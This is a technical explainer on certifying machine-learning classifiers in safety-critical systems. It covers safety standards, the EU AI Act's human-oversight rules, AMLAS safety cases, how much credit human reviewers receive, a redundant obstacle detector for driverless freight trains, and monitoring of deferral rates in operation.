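UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, including cars with no human driver. It requires the developer to present a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, but sets no pass-or-fail limits on performance. A developer who relies on remote helpers would have to include them in that argument. After the school bus incident in Austin, an assessor would have good reason to ask how often the helpers give wrong answers.

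The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Applicants define the conditions in which the model may operate and monitor whether its inputs stay within them. When a model that finds the runway gives no answer, the crew can use other instruments or abandon the landing and climb away. Deferral works here because the aircraft can fly without the model. If the aircraft can't do without a function, deferral alone isn't enough, and the function needs a back-up that works for the rest of the flight.

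Railways are the easiest case in principle, since signalling engineers have long designed equipment so that a fault stops the train. EN 50129 recognises designs that are safe because they detect a fault quickly and force a safe state, which is close to what a monitor does for a classifier. But the safe state depends on the situation, since a train on fire in a tunnel should usually keep going until it has left the tunnel. EN 50128, a software standard that was replaced in 2023, advised against using AI to correct faults at any of the four SILs.

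### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It is a law, not a technical standard, and it also applies outside functional safety. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

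This duty was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but has been postponed. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules on high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring in the earlier group and medical devices in the later one, so the loan classifier would come under Article 14 before the mammography model. Cars, trains and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, and Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

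A system that defers doesn't automatically comply with Article 14, because deferral shows people only the cases the system is unsure about, and the article also covers the decisions it makes with confidence. Sending 20% of cases to a reviewer isn't enough if nobody can see and reverse the other decisions. Knowing about automation bias may not be enough either, since clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues missed more treatments despite an explicit warning.

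The Act comes close to fixing a review rate for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two people must separately verify each match before anyone acts on it, however confident the system was, with some exceptions for police and border control.

### Deferral rates and certificates

None of these standards sets a required deferral rate, and a deferral rate doesn't count as proof of safety under any of them. The right rate depends on the classifier, the inputs and what happens after the hand-over, so a fixed rate would make little sense in a general standard. A measured rate can still be supporting evidence, for example that the number of stops or reviews is manageable.

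A component's certificate also doesn't establish the SIL of the whole safety function. The IEC leaves certification to independent bodies. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a consultancy's introduction, explains that these bodies often assess single components, which manufacturers can then reuse in different industries. But the draft third edition states that only a complete safety function has a final SIL. For the robot, that function includes the camera, the classifier, the monitor and the brake. A certified monitor may be suitable for a SIL 2 function, under the conditions in its manual, without making the robot's stopping function SIL 2.

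The human reviewers are the least certain part of the system. iTeh Standards' draft allows a person to be part of a safety-related system but doesn't consider the human factors of the design in detail. An assessor can check that the worker's screen functions and that the arm waits for an answer, but the certificate may not cover whether the worker gives the right answer at the end of a night shift.

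An approval does not automatically carry over to a changed system. Retraining the classifier, replacing the camera, moving the robot to a darker hall or changing the deferral threshold can all undermine the evidence behind the approval. A manager who lowers the threshold on a busy day to shorten the reviewers' queue is changing a safety-related system, so someone has to analyse how the change affects safety before it takes effect.

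## Making the safety argument and keeping it valid in operation

Standards for learned classifiers are still incomplete, so a builder has to argue directly that the system is safe. This argument, called a safety case, starts from a claim about the whole system, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York set out a method for making such a case for learned components in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

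### Four claims and their evidence

AMLAS has six stages. In the first two, the builder works out what the learned component must do for the system to be safe and turns this into measurable requirements. The other four cover the data, the training, independent tests and the installed component. Each stage comes with a template for its part of the safety argument. In the last stage, the builder has to show that the system watches for errors that could cause harm and responds acceptably when it finds one, for example by deferring to a human.

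Builders who follow the method also account for any person who provides oversight or a fallback, including weaknesses such as automation bias. But the method covers only the learned component, so evidence about the reviewers and the brakes belongs in the safety case for the whole system.

For the factory robot, the top claim could be that the arm will not hit anyone, given the hall, the lighting and the camera that the builder has described. Four smaller claims support it:

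| Claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The automated decisions are accurate enough | An upper bound on dangerous errors, from data the developers never used | Wrong labels, repeated scenes, changed inputs |
| The system catches unknown inputs | The share deferred for each type, in tests designed by a separate team | A type nobody thought of |
| A deferred case reaches someone who can act in time | Timed trials with real deferred cases on a busy day | Queues, tired reviewers, an unclear screen |
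| The system is safe while it waits | Measured stopping times, including after a lost connection | A place where stopping is dangerous |

If the arm stops at once and stays stopped, a slow answer from the worker at the screen only delays production. But if the worker answers wrongly and restarts the arm, it may hurt someone within reach, so the restart needs its own protection, such as a second check at the gate.

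The second claim covers several kinds of gap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a road-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the detector was designed for. A rare European sign is within them but hardly appears in the training data. A third sign may be in the data, but the network has failed to learn it. Checking the car's location would deal with the first, and a novelty detector may catch the second. The third could look familiar to a novelty detector, so the builder has to find it through ordinary accuracy tests.

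*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians and includes an unknown-input detector. The system runs only in a simulator, under deliberately narrow conditions, but its safety case still contains 34 items of evidence. One lesson was that simulated images are particularly limited as examples of scenes without pedestrians.

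### What testing alone can show

Suppose the robot's classifier makes ten independent decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and any wrong one is a dangerous failure. SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours:

10⁻⁶ / 36,000 = 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹

No more than 2.8 in 100 billion decisions may fail. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about three million hours (some 340 years) of operation without a dangerous failure, by the sample-size formula given earlier. A thousand robots could finish in 125 days, but someone would have to check whether each of the 108 billion decisions was right. Any change to the classifier would mean starting the test again.

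Errors are dangerous only when someone is within reach. If someone comes within reach once an hour, the system is allowed to miss one person in a million. Several images of the same person hardly improve the chance of detecting them, because the images are nearly identical. The test still takes three million hours, because the limit on dangerous errors is set per hour.

Even a test that long would cover only the conditions in which the robots ran. Sahu and Carlan (2024) point out in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* that test-set results are hard to extrapolate to all operating conditions, because critical situations may be missing or rare in the data.

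Testing alone therefore can't realistically show that a single classifier meets SIL 2. The builder needs another safeguard, which could be a conventional device, a second detector or a person.

### How much credit a human reviewer gets

Chemical plants have long relied on operators who respond to alarms. Their engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), assigning each independent safeguard a probability of failing when needed and multiplying these probabilities. If an operator has to act, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, counts that person as part of the safety-related system. HSE gives 0.1 as the usual assumption for the probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly. Claiming a lower figure requires exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training.

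Other sources are similarly cautious about crediting human responses. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, a chemical engineering paper, presents a tool for checking whether an alarm response can be assigned a failure probability of 0.1. The tool does not cover a further tenfold reduction. According to Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), some companies give human responses no credit, partly because human error rates are hard to measure at a particular site.

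For a safeguard to receive credit, Process Improvement Institute requires it to be independent of the original fault and of the other safeguards, capable of stopping the accident, maintained, validated, and documented in records that someone audits. The trade article *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* adds that the operator needs written steps and must finish them before the hazard can cause harm.

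The effect on a deferring system is easy to calculate. A dangerous demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act to prevent harm. Suppose the system defers 5% of dangerous demands, stays in its hazardous state while it waits, and the reviewer fails on one in ten:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

The review path alone then fails on 0.5% of demands. SIL 3 requires a failure rate below 0.1%, so the function can't exceed SIL 2, however good the classifier is. SIL 2 leaves only 0.5% for failures of the classifier, the monitor and the brake together. To reach SIL 3 with the same reviewer, the system would have to defer fewer than 1% of dangerous demands.

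The 5% must be the deferral rate for dangerous demands, which can be much higher than the overall rate. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, it was at least four times as high for some methods. If the robot's system deferred 40% of dangerous demands, the review path would fail on 4% of them and limit the function to SIL 1.

These per-demand limits apply only to functions needed at most once a year. If someone walks up to the robot every hour, a path that fails on 0.5% of demands causes 0.005 dangerous failures an hour, which is 500 times the maximum rate for SIL 1.

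A failure rate of one in ten may also be too optimistic for deferred cases. It was meant for an operator who gets a clear alarm and follows a written procedure, whereas a reviewer gets a case because it is unclear. In the wildlife study, people were wrong on about 40% of the deferred photographs. This is another reason for the system to stop the arm before asking the reviewer.

### A full example: driverless freight trains

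In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculate the risk of using such a system on a freight train that has no staff on board and runs at up to 120 km/h on ordinary tracks. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) describe the design more fully in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. The signalling system keeps other trains away, so the detector only has to find unexpected obstacles, such as people, fallen trees or cars on a level crossing.

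Obstacle detection uses machine learning, but the controller that acts on its results is conventional and can be certified under existing railway standards. If an obstacle is far away, the controller slows the train with the ordinary brakes and stops it if the obstacle stays there. If the obstacle is too close, the controller uses the emergency brakes. If the train loses a vital function such as obstacle detection, it makes an emergency stop. A person then takes over remotely or comes on board to drive, so nobody has to respond until the train has stopped.

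The detector has three modules, each with two channels. The two channels have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, and signals a fault if their results keep differing. The train brakes unless all three modules report that the track is clear.

The researchers assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, that an obstacle or degraded sensor data occurs twice in 24 hours, and that all channels fail independently. The limit is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the upper end of SIL 3.

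| Detector | Chance of a miss | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 0.0016² = 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules | 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Two modules slightly exceed the limit, while three are almost 300 times below it. Also modelling faults in the sensors, wiring and voter hardly changed the result.

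The 4% was assumed, not measured on trains. Published results suggested that neither kind of channel could yet get below 2%, and railway experts found the model's estimates plausible. To measure the rate for a real network, the researchers propose grouping the images it recognises as obstacles by how it processes them. A tester then draws random obstacle images until every group has appeared, and continues until any overlooked type of obstacle would probably have appeared too. So far they have tried their analysis of the network only on handwritten digits, because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed.

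Redundancy makes testing look much easier. Testing one channel on 74 random obstacles without a miss is enough to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 4% of obstacles. Showing directly that the whole detector meets its limit would take about 2.5 million obstacles.

Peleska and colleagues conclude that freight and metro trains with this design can already be certified if UL 4600 and ISO 21448 are used alongside the railway standards. They exclude high-speed passenger trains, for which they know of no sufficiently reliable obstacle detection.

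### Whether the channels really fail independently

The result depends almost entirely on the six channels missing obstacles independently of one another. Suppose all six miss the same one obstacle in a thousand, such as a person in dark clothes at night. The detector then has at least 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, more than 800 times the limit. To stay within the limit, all six channels must miss the same obstacle less than about once in 830,000 obstacles.

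The researchers propose a statistical test of independence. For each test image, they identify the pixels that led each channel to its answer, then use a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets of pixels are related. One channel might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. If the test finds a relationship, the builder retrains or redesigns the network; otherwise, the researchers multiply the two error rates.

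This last step is hard to justify. Two channels that look at different parts of a car can still both miss it when the whole car is dark or half hidden. A test can also fail to detect a relationship that exists, especially if the test is small. In the experiments by Khokhar and colleagues, two classifiers shared far more errors than independence would have predicted. Counting the obstacles that every channel misses would be more direct, but ruling out a shared miss rate of one in 830,000 again takes about 2.5 million obstacles. The builder of the redundant design therefore still needs the large test unless there is another good reason to believe the channels' errors are independent.

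Peleska and colleagues address two other objections. The first is that bad weather can blind every camera at once. They expect at least one channel to detect fog or snow from the images themselves, and the train would then stop. The second is that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, whereas a neural network's errors are systematic. They acknowledge this and rely on UL 4600 and ISO 21448, which let a builder take such errors into account, although changing the standard doesn't make the errors independent.

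They also suggest adding other technologies, such as radar, laser scanners or infrared. This is probably the best remedy, because darkness affects a camera much more than it affects radar.

Redundancy also causes more unnecessary stops, because a report from any of the six channels brakes the train. If each channel gave one false alarm per 100 hours, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours. The researchers suggest that, once the channels improve, agreement between two of the three modules could be enough.

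### Watching the deferral rate

A safety case approved before use can become wrong later, so the operator has to keep checking its claims. The deferral rate is the easiest figure to watch. Its control limits, the range expected from chance alone, are usually set at three standard deviations:

limits = rate ± 3 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of cases)

For a system that normally defers 5% of 2,000 cases a day, the control limits are about 3.5% and 6.5%, or 71 to 129 deferrals. The daily rate will fall outside them by chance about one day a year. If the true rate rises to 6%, the daily rate will fall outside them on only about one day in five. If the rate is instead calculated weekly, over 14,000 cases, the limits narrow to 4.4% and 5.6%, and the weekly rate would nearly always fall outside them after such a rise.

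The formula assumes independent cases. If one dirty camera can cause a long run of deferrals, deferrals on normal days vary more than the formula predicts, and it is better to base the limits on past variation. The operator should also keep the limits fixed. Hodge and colleagues contrast sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, with slow ones, such as plants growing around a farm robot. If the operator recalculates the limits every month, the limits will shift with a slow change and the operator will never detect it.

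Even with control limits on the deferral rate, a broken novelty detector can go unnoticed. If the detector normally defers nine unknown inputs a day and stops working, total deferrals fall from about 100 a day to 91, and the control chart would take more than two months on average to signal the change.

A more direct check is to feed the detector 20 recorded unfamiliar inputs every day, without letting the results control the machine. If it normally flags 18 and one day flags two, it is clearly faulty. This check works only for known kinds of unfamiliar input. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), a monitor moved a platoon of automated vehicles into cautious fallback states even when speed and distance looked normal, but it occasionally missed a problem.

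The builder should decide in advance what the system does immediately after a signal, who assesses the effect on safety and how they fix the cause.

Operators also need to count how often the safety function acts. *The 61508 Operators Hymn sheet* (The 61508 Association, 2023) tells them to report every demand on a SIL-rated function, whether or not the function worked. If engineers designed a function for one demand a year and it acts every week, the per-demand limits no longer apply.

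### Auditing the automated decisions

Sahu and Carlan suggest measuring the remaining risk by the inputs that pass the runtime monitor but still produce failures. Reviewers never see these inputs, so the operator has to check a random sample of automated decisions to find them.

In the example, the system makes about 1,900 automated decisions a day. Checking 50 of them raises the reviewers' daily caseload from 100 to 150. If they find no errors in six days, or 300 checks, they can be 95% confident that selective risk is below 1%. Reaching the same confidence for 0.1% takes 60 days without an error. If selective risk has risen to 3%, reviewers will find about three errors every two days. An audit of this size can therefore detect serious deterioration, but it is far too small to confirm a SIL.

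The sample must be random, and the auditors should give their own answer before they see the classifier's. If only 1% of automated cases are dangerous, an audit of 50 a day includes a dangerous case about every two days. The operator can check extra cases close to the deferral threshold, where errors are more likely, but should count them separately so that they don't distort the estimate for ordinary cases. Reports of accidents and near misses may reveal errors that the classifier made with high confidence and that a small sample would miss.

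Some researchers want to link such evidence to the safety case automatically. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) proposes calculating how much confidence to place in the safety case for an automated parking system, based partly on evidence from operation. A drop in the calculated confidence could prompt a review, but the calculation wouldn't reflect undetected errors.

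### What a change does to the certificate

An assessor must accept evidence about the change before a builder can rely on the old certificate for a retrained model or a different threshold. AMLAS requires the builder to repeat the deployment stage for every update. If the inputs have shifted enough to require retraining, Hodge and colleagues recommend going back to the system specification and updating the safety case and the description of the operating conditions.

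The amount of new evidence depends on the change:

| Change | Evidence that may no longer be valid |
|---|---|
| Less deferral | The error bound, because the system now decides less certain cases |
| More deferral | Staffing and response times, and possibly the error bound, because selective risk can rise |
| Retrained classifier | Accuracy, calibration, the threshold, the reviewers' error rate on deferred cases, and the novelty detector if it uses the network's features |
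| New reviewers or a new screen | The reviewers' error rate and response times |

A retrained classifier may need a new threshold even if it is more accurate. Suppose the old classifier deferred 5% of cases at a confidence threshold of 0.9. The new one may defer only 2% at the same threshold because it is more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. The builder therefore has to choose the threshold again and test it on fresh data.

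A builder who expects to adjust the threshold can test several settings in advance and ask the assessor to approve each one along with the staffing it needs. The manager could then switch between approved settings on a busy day without a new assessment.

Hawkins and colleagues describe shadow deployment, in which a new model runs on real inputs while a stable system stays in control. The builder can compare the two models' decisions and deferrals and have people check the cases where they differ. People also need to check a random sample of the cases where the models agree, since both may be wrong.
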